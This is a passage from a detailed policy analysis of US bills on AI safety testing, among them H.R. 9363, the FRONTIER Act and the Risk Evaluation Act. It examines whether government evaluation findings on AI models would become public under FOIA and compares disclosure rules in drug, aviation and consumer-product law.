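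In July, members moved the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The Act mainly concerns developers' duties.

### How H.R. 9363 changed before the vote

The AI Security and Innovation Act would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keep it inside NIST, and deny it any power to regulate. On June 25 the House Science Committee replaced the bill's whole text with the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), offered by Obernolte. The committee described the changes as conforming and technical, but a comparison with the June 16 draft shows that a few affect publication.

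The draft required the director to publish standards, guidelines and best practices after consulting developers, but the substitute does not. The practical effect may be small, because NIST's laboratories can still publish such guidance under their existing powers. Under the substitute, the center would have to publish only its definition of a "covered artificial intelligence system", the category of models with implications for national or economic security.

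The substitute also added an "integrity" clause that would put the center's publications, including its evaluations, through the internal review that NIST's laboratories use, where the director finds that practicable. Review could catch mistakes and make a score harder for a developer to attack. It could also delay publication, because the clause sets no deadline. The clause wouldn't stop the White House from telling the center not to publish anything.

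The draft's secrecy clause named both "covered entities" and developers of the most advanced systems, while the substitute names only covered entities. The change probably makes no difference, because a covered entity is any organization with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate the relevant systems. Both OpenAI and a nonprofit that tests its models would qualify.

The main rule on publishing evaluations stayed the same. The director "may" make them public "as the Director determines appropriate".

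### Which evaluations the director could publish

The publication power covers evaluations conducted under the bill's paragraph (c)(1)(C), which deals with tests of American models, models from adversary countries such as China, and security flaws in AI systems generally. The publication clause does not refer to the preceding paragraph, (c)(1)(B), which deals with the voluntary agreements under which companies lend their models for testing.

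The test in the example file seems to fall under both paragraphs (B) and (C), since it examined an American model under a voluntary agreement. A developer could argue that Congress deliberately left tests under voluntary agreements out of the publication power. The director could make the better argument that paragraph (B) only requires a process for signing agreements, while paragraph (C) covers the testing itself. Still, a director who didn't want to publish an embarrassing score could use the gap as an excuse.

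CAISI can already publish evaluations and has done so without a statute. Putting this power into law would have two advantages. It would explicitly give the decision to the director, although the commerce secretary would choose the director and could presumably remove one who published too much. It would also reassure officials who worry about the Trade Secrets Act, because the act punishes them only for disclosures that the law doesn't authorize.

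Under the bill, the commerce secretary would send an annual report to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. The report would have to compare American and foreign AI capabilities and describe new capabilities that might affect national security, but it could do both without naming a model or giving a score. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

### Whether a score is information the developer "provided"

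The secrecy clause covers "any information shared with or provided to the Director by a covered entity". Such information would be exempt from FOIA under Exemption 3, which lets agencies withhold records that another statute makes secret. The center couldn't make the information public without the developer's consent, and no government could use it to regulate the related activity. The clause clearly covers the developer's technical details, document (b). It is less clear whether it also covers a score that CAISI's staff measured on a model the developer lent them.

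On a narrow reading, H.R. 9363 doesn't protect test scores from disclosure, because the developer provided a model and some documents, and the testers produced the score. Courts made a similar distinction under FOIA Exemption 4 in the hospital audit case. The CRADA statute also supports this reading, since it has a separate rule to protect the results of joint research and H.R. 9363 has none.

The publication clause also supports the narrow reading. It lets the director publish evaluations of American models when the director thinks it appropriate, and doesn't mention the developer's consent. If every score on a borrowed model belonged to the developer, the developer would in effect decide whether to publish it.

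On a broad reading, the score is secret because it consists of information that came from the company. Testers often reach an unreleased model through the developer's servers, which send every answer the testers grade. A developer could argue that counting those answers doesn't make them government property. It could add that the publication clause would still be useful, because the director could publish tests of Chinese models that anyone can download, or of American products that CAISI had bought access to like any other customer.

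The narrow reading seems stronger, at least for a summary score. The broad reading is more persuasive for the transcripts, which contain the model's output. But a developer could cite the word "any" to support the broad reading, and no court has interpreted the clause. A cautious NIST lawyer might also prefer the broad reading, since publishing a score by mistake could end the center's relationship with a developer.

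The ban on regulatory use gives the administration a reason to prefer the narrow reading, under which a CAISI score isn't the developer's information. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model shortly before the Commerce Department imposed its June export controls. If the score counted as the developer's information, the department couldn't base a similar restriction on it. Government lawyers would find it hard to argue in a FOIA case that a score belongs to the developer while arguing in an export case that it belongs to the government.

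The table compares the two readings with current law. It assumes that the test was unclassified and the agreement isn't a CRADA.

| Document | Current law | H.R. 9363, narrow reading | H.R. 9363, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Testing agreement | Mostly open | Mostly open, without details that the developer supplied | NIST might also withhold terms that the developer proposed |
| (b) Developer's technical details | Nearly all secret, if NIST can justify it | Secret unless the developer consents | Secret unless the developer consents |
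| (c) Scores and conclusion | The requester has the better argument | The same, and the director may publish them | Secret unless the developer consents |
| (d) Method of the bypass | NIST resists on weak grounds | The same, but anything the developer supplied is secret | Secret unless the developer consents |
| (e) Internal memo | Advice is secret; separable facts are open | The same, but facts from the developer are secret | Advice, facts from the developer and scores are all secret |

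### How the bill could leave less open than current law

Even on the narrow reading, H.R. 9363 would make developers' information harder to get. Exemption 4 requires proof that a company keeps the information private, and generally an explanation of the harm from disclosure. Under H.R. 9363, NIST would only have to show that a covered entity had provided the information for the center's work, not that the information was sensitive or that its release would harm anyone.

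The bill would also restrict what NIST can publish voluntarily. NIST can currently publish material from a developer if it isn't confidential, but the bill would require the developer's consent to publish any information the developer had provided, even if it was harmless.

On the broad reading, developers could veto publication of the government's conclusions about their products. They would have a strong incentive to approve the release of good scores and block bad ones. The published record would then make American models look safer than they are, and a customer couldn't tell whether a missing score meant a bad result or no test.

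The bill restricts what the center can make public, but not what it can give to a committee of Congress, so a committee's subpoena for document (c) should work as well as it does now. The director could also share information with similar institutes in friendly countries, such as UK AISI. Someone in Britain might then request it, but the UK government could try to refuse on international relations grounds.

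The secrecy rule would end with the rest of the section after five years, unless Congress renewed it. The 2015 cybersecurity law has a saving clause that keeps older information secret after the law expires, but this bill has none. A requester could therefore argue in late 2031 or 2032 that developers' old information had lost its special protection. Exemption 4 would still apply, and by then few people would care about most of the models.

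People who want information about tests CAISI has already run have a reason to request it before a bill like this becomes law. Passing the bill wouldn't necessarily defeat a pending request, because the clause covers information that developers provide for the center's duties under the new section, and they couldn't have provided any for that purpose before the section existed. But courts have sometimes applied new secrecy laws to old requests. In *Southwest Center for Biological Diversity v. Department of Agriculture* (2002), an appeals court let the government withhold the locations of goshawk nests under a law Congress passed after the group had requested them.

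### Whether developers need a promise of secrecy

The bill has a secrecy clause because the center couldn't demand models and would depend on companies to volunteer them. A developer takes a risk when it lends the government an unreleased model with weakened safeguards, and its lawyers can't be sure how a judge will apply Exemption 4 to AI testing. A clear rule in statute would remove that doubt. If developers stopped cooperating, the center would have no findings to publish, and officials would learn about dangerous flaws later or not at all.

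That is a good argument for protecting documents (b) and (d), but a much less convincing one for protecting the scores. Five American developers signed agreements with no secrecy statute in place, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept cooperating after the two institutes published joint reports on their models. In April, Obernolte himself sponsored a CAISI bill without a FOIA exemption.

The record isn't conclusive, because the testing agreements are unpublished and may already contain promises of secrecy. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also joined long after the last joint report on an American model, so they may have expected the center to keep their results private. But if the aim is to reassure companies about what they hand over, Congress could protect only that material and state that the protection doesn't cover the center's own measurements. H.R. 9363 leaves developers and requesters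 to litigate whether those measurements are protected.

### The amendments in committee

The committee considered seven amendments to the substitute. None concerned secrecy or would have changed "may publish" to "shall publish". The committee adopted three by voice vote, and members withdrew the other four.

| Amendment | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support standards for testing AI agents | Bill Foster, Democrat | Adopted |
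| Include research on explaining how models work | Valerie Foushee, Democrat | Adopted |
| Assess AI systems that do AI research on their own | George Whitesides, Democrat | Adopted |
| Assess risks to children | Valerie Foushee, Democrat | Withdrawn |
| Raise the center's authorization to $100 million a year | Jay Obernolte, Republican | Withdrawn |
| Authorize $38 million for 2027, including $10 million to repay loans | Zoe Lofgren, Democrat | Withdrawn |
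| Remove the limit of 15 specially hired technical experts | Jay Obernolte, Republican | Withdrawn |

Foushee's withdrawn proposal came closest to addressing disclosure. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) would have added child-safety problems to the evaluations that the director may publish, and "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the threats that the center examines. Its only other change to the publication rule was to reword a cross-reference.

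Most of the debate was about money. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" but accepted that nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Babin supported a higher amount and promised to work on it but didn't want to "undermine future progress on the bill".

Some members may have been unhappy with the publication clause even though there was no amendment on it. The ranking Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, complained in a statement from her office that Republicans had rejected some Democratic priorities or prevented members from raising them. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to drop a different bill if she offered an amendment on data centers. Lofgren's examples were data centers, community colleges and young people's exposure to AI, so there's no sign that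 a publication duty was among the blocked proposals.

### What could happen to the bills next

Obernolte expected to settle the funding when the bill was ready for the House floor, and sponsors could change the secrecy clause then. They could also attach the bill to a larger one. The 2020 law that H.R. 9363 would amend passed this way, as part of that year's defense authorization act.

If this Congress ends before a bill passes, the sponsors will have to start again under Democratic majorities. Cantwell, a sponsor of S. 3952, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and Lofgren is the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. They could start from any of the four texts. Of these, the April bill poses the least risk to disclosure of findings under FOIA, and only the Great American AI Act would require developers to publish their own test results.

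Trump could still veto a new bill, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that CAISI should concentrate on standards. A bill without a publication duty is therefore easier to pass, so sponsors who mainly want to secure the center's future have a reason to leave the duty out.

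## Whether mandatory-testing bills would make findings public

Several proposals in Congress would make testing compulsory for developers of the most capable AI models, but a law can require testing and still keep the results secret. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require testing but not publication. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to publish redacted reports by private inspectors. It would also require the commerce secretary to publish any final order restricting a dangerous model. That order could contain a government finding like document (c) in the example file, which gives the scores and conclusion.

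By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*: a revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

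### Why compulsory testing doesn't settle publication

Bank regulators keep some findings confidential and publish others. Federal examinations are mandatory, but each bank receives a rating that it may not disclose. The Federal Reserve also runs stress tests, which estimate how large banks would cope with a severe recession. It publishes a summary of those results because Congress wrote a separate rule requiring it.

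If Congress made AI testing compulsory and added no rule on publication or secrecy, FOIA would apply. A requester would be somewhat better off than under the voluntary system, because the government could no longer argue that disclosure would drive developers away from testing. The five-year secrecy rule for joint research under a CRADA would probably not apply, since a company that submits a model under legal compulsion isn't doing joint research with a government laboratory. Exemption 4 would still protect the developer's technical details, because the exemption depends mainly on whether the company keeps them private, not on whether it submitted them voluntarily.

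Developers would also have more reason to lobby for a secrecy clause, since they could no longer protect themselves by refusing a test.

### The Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act compared

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) came from Jay Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes it as the "frontier-oversight core" of the Great American AI Act. The table uses the July text.

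| | Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Private organizations with a Commerce Department license, which the developer hires |
| Penalty for refusing | At least $1 million a day, and a ban on releasing the model | Up to $1 million a day for each violation |
| Who receives the results | The developer; Congress gets an analysis of the outcomes, with yearly updates | The developer and the Commerce Department, at least every six months; state attorneys general who opt in |
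| What must become public | Nothing | A summary and redacted copy of each regular report, within 30 days; final orders restricting a model, with no deadline |
| What the published reports may leave out | No rule | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, and details that would harm public safety, national security or privacy |
| FOIA | No special rule | An exemption for the private assessors' reports and supporting materials |
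| Status | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025 | Sent to two House committees on July 23, 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act's dates come from LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both bills will expire with this Congress unless they become law first.

Both bills cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). As training becomes more efficient, a developer could realistically train a leading model with less computing power and would not have to report on it. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a resolution approving it.

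### Compulsory testing in a classified program

The Risk Evaluation Act would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program of "standardized and classified testing" of AI models, including attempts to jailbreak them. The department could demand a model's code, its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. It would send the developer a formal report on the risks it found.

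Within 360 days, the department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would have to "summarize and analyze outcomes from testing", but it could do that without naming a model, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the plan.

The bill has no clause on FOIA, so a member of the public could request a score. The word "classified" wouldn't automatically make every result secret, because an official would still have to classify it under the usual rules. But the department could fairly easily defend withholding results from a program that Congress had described as classified. Some results about nuclear weapons would also be unavailable because the Atomic Energy Act treats weapon design information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

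The ban on releasing a model wouldn't reveal a finding either. A developer could release its model whatever its test results, as long as it took part in the program and gave the department what it requested. If the government stopped a release, the public would learn that the company had refused to cooperate, not how the model had scored.

Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill. The bill was probably the Risk Evaluation Act. The same day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Hawley's safety bill and two other Senate proposals had no timetable for a vote.

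### The reports that developers would publish

The July FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. It would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge and leave the examination to licensed "independent verification organizations". Only "very large" developers would have to hire one, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

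The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards and governance keep catastrophic risk low enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Its report would have to describe any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness". The report would cover only catastrophic risks in which the harm comes from a single incident. State laws also have this limit, but the June draft did not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

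The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. During that time it would have to tell the verifier how it planned to fix the problems, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether the plan was good enough. The opinion would go to the developer and then to the Commerce Department, but the bill doesn't require either to publish it.

A larger gap is that the publication duty covers only the regular reports. If a verifier learns that an earlier report was too optimistic, for instance because a model has developed a dangerous new capability, it must send a supplemental report within seven days, but that report need not be published. The public could therefore read in March that a company's safeguards were adequate without learning in April that the verifier had changed its mind. The next regular report should correct this, but it might not appear for months.

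Developers would first decide what to redact, but they could redact only as much as "reasonably necessary" and would have to describe and justify each redaction. A developer might argue that a failure rate reveals something about its "risk-prevention mechanisms", though that reading seems too broad. The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general, but not journalists or customers, could ask the under secretary to review a redaction, and the under secretary would have 30 days to decide.

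Requesters couldn't easily use FOIA to get around the redactions, because the bill exempts the reports, summaries and supporting materials that the under secretary receives under the verification rules. Since 2009, FOIA has required new secrecy statutes to cite Exemption 3 specifically, but this clause cites only FOIA as a whole. A requester could argue that the clause therefore doesn't qualify under Exemption 3, though a judge might well follow Congress's obvious intention.

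Like the June draft, the bill would require developers to publish the results of their own catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. They could delay publication if they released the model confidentially for security reasons, as long as they sent the report to the under secretary. A model available only to trusted partners could therefore be in use for some time before the public saw any results.

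### How an order to block a model could reveal a finding

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the verifiers' reports, such an order would contain the government's own conclusion.

The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. To make the order final, the secretary would have to write a statement of the facts and the main reasons. The department would have to include a technical assessment with the statement only if it had published relevant testing methods, which it would then have to apply.

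The secretary must publish each final order, and the order must include the written statement. For the example file, this could put the substance of document (c) on a government website, along with the model's name. The secretary could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to explain why. The technical assessment should come with the statement, although a secretary reluctant to publish it might call it an attachment and withhold it.

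The bill doesn't require the secretary to publish provisional orders, and many disputes might end at that stage. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than a month, and a developer that fixed a flaw that quickly could avoid a final order. If the provisional order expired, the government might publish nothing. But if the secretary lifted it because the danger had passed, the bill would require publication of that decision and its basis. Developers would often prefer an early decision that let them resume sales to waiting several more weeks, so some findings would probably be published this way.

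Congress would learn more, and sooner. The secretary would have to send any emergency order, even a provisional one, and any technical assessment within three days to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and both judiciary committees. The submission would have to be unclassified as far as practicable, which would make it easier for a committee to publish.

The bill would also make these orders the government's only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials couldn't avoid the publication rule by using export controls instead.

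### The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Transformer reports that Trahan's revision sets no binding federal safety standards but still lets the government block dangerous models. Whether the public would see the findings depends largely on whether the revision keeps the July text's duties to publish verifiers' reports and final orders. Without those duties, officials could block a model in private, which would make the power much less useful to the public.

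The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would reveal a little even without a publication clause, because people would notice if an announced model never appeared. But they wouldn't know whether it had failed a test, and careful developers would stop announcing models before approval.

Existing law could require more disclosure. FOIA requires agencies to post the final opinions and orders from cases they decide, even if nobody requests them, and administrative law counts licensing decisions as orders. Unless the MONITOR Act changed this, the regulator would probably have to post any decision refusing a license, with the exempt passages blacked out. A developer could avoid a refusal by withdrawing its application first. Enforcement is also weak, because the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2017 that a judge can order an agency to give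 such records to the person who sues but can't order it to post them publicly.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This could help officials learn more about unreleased models, but it might make FOIA less useful. FOIA covers records that an agency has created or obtained and controls. If an evaluator reads a score on a company's screen and doesn't copy it into a government file, there may be no agency record to request. A formal report to the regulator would be an agency record, though FOIA's usual exemptions would apply unless the Act replaced them.

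The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Someone whose network a model had attacked could sue and ask the court to order the developer to hand over its copy of a government evaluation. Judges often let companies keep such documents confidential during a case, but a finding that became evidence at trial would be hard to keep secret. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

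### The self-improvement bill and Cantwell's framework

In August 2026, Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. Under the bill, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, CAISI would track AI systems' ability to do AI research and test for it before models are released. CAISI could also request a developer's internal figures, such as estimates of how much work AI completes without human review.

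The bill would strengthen the present testing agreements, but it gives only a power to "request" figures, which is weaker than a power to demand them. The sponsors' description mentions no duty to publish the results and no penalty for refusing. Unless the bill adds its own rule, FOIA would treat CAISI's own measurements like document (c) and the company's figures like document (b), the developer's technical details.

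Maria Cantwell's October framework combines government testing with a requirement that developers publicly disclose risks. Whether this would make a government finding public depends on how Congress defines the risks that must be disclosed. If developers had to disclose every serious risk they knew about, they would have to include any that government testers had reported to them, but they could leave those out if the requirement covered only risks they had identified themselves.

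In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) criticizes the framework and argues that a federal framework must override state laws to avoid a costly patchwork.

### What the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These laws apply to companies and can't make a federal agency publish a score. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, but none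 of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer.

### The example file under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the developer is large enough to need a verifier, and the bypass lets users get help with a biological weapon. The table shows what the July text would make public if the verifier found the flaw, and if the commerce secretary then issued a final order.

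| Document | The verifier's regular report | The secretary's final order |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Testing agreement | The developer's contract with the verifier stays private, but the report must describe the verifier's methods and any limits on its access | No agreement is necessary |
| (b) Developer's technical details | The developer blacks them out | The secretary blacks them out |
| (c) Scores and conclusion | The developer publishes the conclusion within 30 days, perhaps without the scores | The secretary publishes the factual basis and reasons, and perhaps the technical assessment |
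| (d) Method of the bypass | The developer blacks it out on security grounds | The secretary blacks it out on security grounds |
| (e) Internal memo | The bill has no effect on it | The main reasons become public, but FOIA still protects the advice |

If CAISI found the flaw in its own voluntary test, the bill wouldn't require it to publish anything. The FOIA exemption for verifiers' reports wouldn't cover CAISI's score, so a requester could still argue that the government had produced the score. The secretary would have to publish the substance of the finding only if relying on it for a final order.

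## How to write a publication duty that works

No law requires CAISI or AISI to publish what they find, and none of the bills to codify CAISI would add such a duty. Older laws offer lessons for drafting one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must publish its reviews of drugs it approves, and US and UK air accident investigators must publish their reports. The US Consumer Product Safety Act is an example to avoid, because it requires a regulator to consult the manufacturer before naming its product.

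The word "shall" matters in these laws, but a good duty also specifies which finding to publish and by when, and keeps redactions narrow. It lets the developer comment but not delay publication, and it lets outsiders go to court.

| | US drug reviews | US air accidents | UK air accidents | US consumer products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | The FDA | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | The Air Accidents Investigation Branch | The Consumer Product Safety Commission |
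| Duty to publish? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in section 6(b), which restricts disclosure |
| Trigger | Approval of a novel drug; for other approved drugs, a third FOIA request | An investigation | An investigation | The commission's wish to disclose something |
| Deadline | 30 days | None, but the board must explain itself to Congress after two years | 12 months "if possible", otherwise a yearly interim statement | None; the manufacturer normally gets at least 15 days' notice |

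### "Shall" or "may"

CAISI already has the power to publish. When the administration stopped CAISI's model reports in June 2026, the center kept testing, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. The administration could keep the results from the public without breaking a law or canceling a test.

The drug law leaves less room for that. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the government "shall publish the action package", which is the FDA's file on an approved drug. British drafters would normally write "must" instead of "shall". Congress added this duty in 2007, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *New drugs*.

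A few extra words can make a publication duty optional. "Shall publish, as appropriate" lets an official decide what is appropriate. A funding condition can have the same effect. Congress told the Consumer Product Safety Commission to build a public database of product hazards, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". Under a similar condition, CAISI has such a small budget that it could claim almost every year that it lacked the money to publish.

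### The report, a summary or a score

The FDA's action package includes documents the agency wrote during its review and a summary of the conclusions from every scientific discipline involved. The summary must note critical disagreements with the company or within the review team and how the agency resolved them.

This gives outsiders a lot to read, but a long file takes a long time to redact. An agency can also cut back on what it posts. The FDA's drug center stopped routinely posting the minutes of some meetings with companies and some of its correspondence with them, according to *US FDA's Streamlined Drug Approval Packages Shine Less Light On Sponsor Interactions*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet. The center said it wanted to prioritize the most scientifically meaningful information. That's a reasonable goal, but a drafter who wants a particular document published should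 name it in the law.

A full report on an AI test would probably mix the institute's scores and conclusion (document (c) in the example file) with the developer's technical details (b) and the bypass method (d). A score alone is easier to release but can mislead. "The safeguards failed in 40% of attempts" could describe five attempts or 5,000, with the developer's monitoring on or off.

The best compromise is a short finding that gives the scores and conclusion, along with the model version, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

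Researchers have proposed standards for this kind of reporting, though mainly for companies and independent testers. *STREAM* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, lists what a developer's report on a chemical or biological evaluation should contain so that outsiders can judge the result. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and legal protection for the researchers who find them. A drafter could borrow from both when defining what a finding must include, though neither would require a government institute to publish its findings.

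### What triggers publication

The FDA's publication duty starts when it approves a drug. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (FDA Law Blog, 2025) explains that the published package also includes the rejection letter if the FDA rejected an earlier version of the application. The duty does not cover rejection letters for drugs that are never approved.

In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 rejection letters in one database. All concerned products it later approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). That September the agency began releasing letters about unapproved drugs too, but it did so by choice and could stop.

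Without the letters, the public depends on the companies for news of a rejection. According to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, companies often issue no press release, and those they do issue often misrepresent or omit many of the FDA's concerns.

An AI law that required publication only after a model's public release would have a similar gap, because a developer could offer the model to selected customers for months and argue that it hadn't released it. The law should therefore treat access for any outside customer as a release, and set a deadline for publishing findings on models that are never released. The drug law does something like this for abandoned applications by making their safety and effectiveness data available on request, unless there are "extraordinary circumstances".

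If the law required publication only after a serious finding, someone would have to decide what counts as serious, and a director under pressure might decide that nothing does. When nothing was published, readers also couldn't tell whether the tests had gone well or had never been run.

The accident laws avoid this problem because the publication duty covers every accident the board investigates. The NTSB must also give Congress a yearly list of the accidents it was required to investigate but didn't, with an explanation, according to the text reprinted by CustomsMobile. An AI institute could publish a similar list of its tests and the developers that refused testing.

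### The deadline

The FDA must publish the package for a novel drug within 30 days of approval, and for other drugs within 30 days of the third FOIA request. It must publish the summary within 48 hours of approval, unless the summary needs redaction.

That exception weakens the 48-hour rule. The FDA's *Communicating Drug Approval Information* (2017), an internal procedure, has staff redact the summary early when managers ask, for instance after a high-profile approval. It gives the web team one to 15 business days to post a redacted package, depending on the package's priority, but sets no time limit for redacting it.

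Packages at the back of the queue can wait for years. The FDA licensed 12 biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs, between March 2015 and July 2018. It had posted final reviews for only four of them because biosimilars were in the lowest of three priority groups, according to Citeline's *Biosimilar Action Packages Low On US FDA Priority List For Redaction*. The top group includes the novel drugs that have the 30-day deadline, so a firm deadline probably helps.

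A statutory deadline doesn't guarantee punctual publication. In its *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures to Disclose New Drug Application Approval*, the consumer group Public Citizen complained about the late publication of drug approval packages. It asked the FDA to post them within three months, three times as long as the statute allows for novel drugs.

Accident investigators get much longer to publish. The U.S. Code requires the NTSB to put each report online free of charge but sets no deadline for finishing it. Since 2024, if a report is unfinished two years after the accident, the board has had to explain why to two congressional committees and update them every 90 days. The UK rules, inherited from a 2010 EU regulation, call for a final report within 12 months if possible. If investigators miss that date, they must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

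A two-year publication deadline would be far too long for AI. An institute that tests before release should have its results by launch day, so a 30-day deadline is realistic. That should include time for redaction.

### Redactions and who decides them

The drug law doesn't authorize the FDA to release anything that FOIA's exemptions cover. An AI law that copied this rule would revive the argument over whether a score is "obtained from a person", and the institute could try to withhold a finished evaluation as internal advice. A short list of grounds for withholding information would work better: confidential information from the developer, working attack methods and classified information.

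The scope of the first ground depends heavily on its wording. "Confidential information that the developer supplied" covers document (b), while "confidential information relating to the developer's products" would probably cover the score as well.

Federal law on accident investigations separates sensitive recordings from the facts in them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't release cockpit audio, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. An AI institute could likewise withhold the transcript of a jailbreak and publish what the jailbreak achieved. The NTSB may also disclose trade secrets to the public to protect health and safety, but it must first give the company notice and a chance to comment, unless the delay would be harmful.

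The institute should make the redactions, since the developer has an interest in making too many. The institute should also explain each one, and an outside body, such as a court or, in Britain, the Information Commissioner, should be able to check them. If a score is properly classified, the law can still require an unclassified conclusion.

### Promises of confidentiality

A developer can ask for secrecy in return for lending its model. If the testing agreement prevails over the duty, every developer will ask.

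The publication duty should apply despite any agreement with a developer. In the United States, the law would also have to override the five-year secrecy rule for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), and it would satisfy the Trade Secrets Act. It seems fair to cover only tests that start after the law takes effect, because developers provided models for earlier tests on other terms.

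A publication duty needs a separate rule for tests run jointly with another government. The NTSB must generally keep records of its part in a foreign accident investigation private until the other country publishes its final report or until two years after the accident, whichever comes first. CAISI and AISI could have a similar arrangement with a shorter limit, perhaps 90 days. Without a limit, each agency could delay publication indefinitely by citing the other's objections.

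### How section 6(b) turned comment into delay

Developers should see a finding before the public does, because they may spot a mistake or need time to fix the flaw. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act shows how this step can delay publication.

The U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* usually requires the commission to give a manufacturer at least 15 days' notice before disclosing information that would let the public identify that manufacturer. The commission must also let the manufacturer comment, and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that disclosure is "fair in the circumstances". If the manufacturer disputes a document's accuracy, the commission must give at least five more days' notice before releasing it. The manufacturer can then sue to stop the release.

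On paper, the two periods total 20 days. The commission can shorten both if it publishes a finding that public health and safety requires it, and it can skip the process if it reasonably believes the product breaks a safety rule.

In practice, the burden is heavier. In *Delay and Secrecy*, a report for Public Citizen, Gregg (2019) found that the commission sent 6,639 notices in 2014, nearly all by mail. In 203 cases, about 3% of the total, it wrote again to tell a company that it was overruling a claim of inaccuracy. Most of the work therefore came from routine consultation, not formal disputes. FOIA requests go through the same process, because the Supreme Court held in 1980 that section 6(b) covers them. If a requested document names 20 companies, the commission has to prepare 20 versions, each with the other 19 names blacked out.

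The commission sometimes avoids the process by not naming the product. In May 2018 it warned parents about babies dying in "inclined sleep products" but didn't name the best-known one, Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play. It then accidentally sent unredacted data to the magazine *Consumer Reports*, which linked the product to at least 19 deaths. The commission and the company publicly named the sleeper one day before the magazine published its article. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million of the sleepers in April 2019, 11 months after the original warning.

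Gregg's other main example is weaker. In 2009 the commission began warning about furniture tipping over, but it didn't name IKEA's Malm dressers until July 2015. A general warning made sense because other companies' furniture also tips over, and Gregg only infers that the commission had IKEA in mind.

Public Citizen wants Congress to repeal the section, and a few bad cases don't show how long a typical disclosure takes. Gregg also overstates the manufacturers' power by calling it an effective "veto". The statute doesn't generally require their consent, and in all four lawsuits Gregg describes, courts refused to give the companies what they wanted. But a small agency may still issue a vague warning to avoid a lawsuit, even one it would probably win.

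One part of section 6(b) does require something close to consent. When a company itself reports a possible hazard, the commission normally can't publish the report unless the company agrees, the commission files a complaint, or the two sides settle. The commission can also publish if it formally finds that public health and safety requires it.

An AI law should give the developer a fixed time to comment and require the institute to publish the developer's reply next to the finding. It shouldn't require the institute to resolve every objection before publishing, or to decide whether disclosure is "fair". Section 6(b) has one rule worth copying, which requires the commission to retract inaccurate or misleading information about a product as prominently as it published it.

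### Who can go to court

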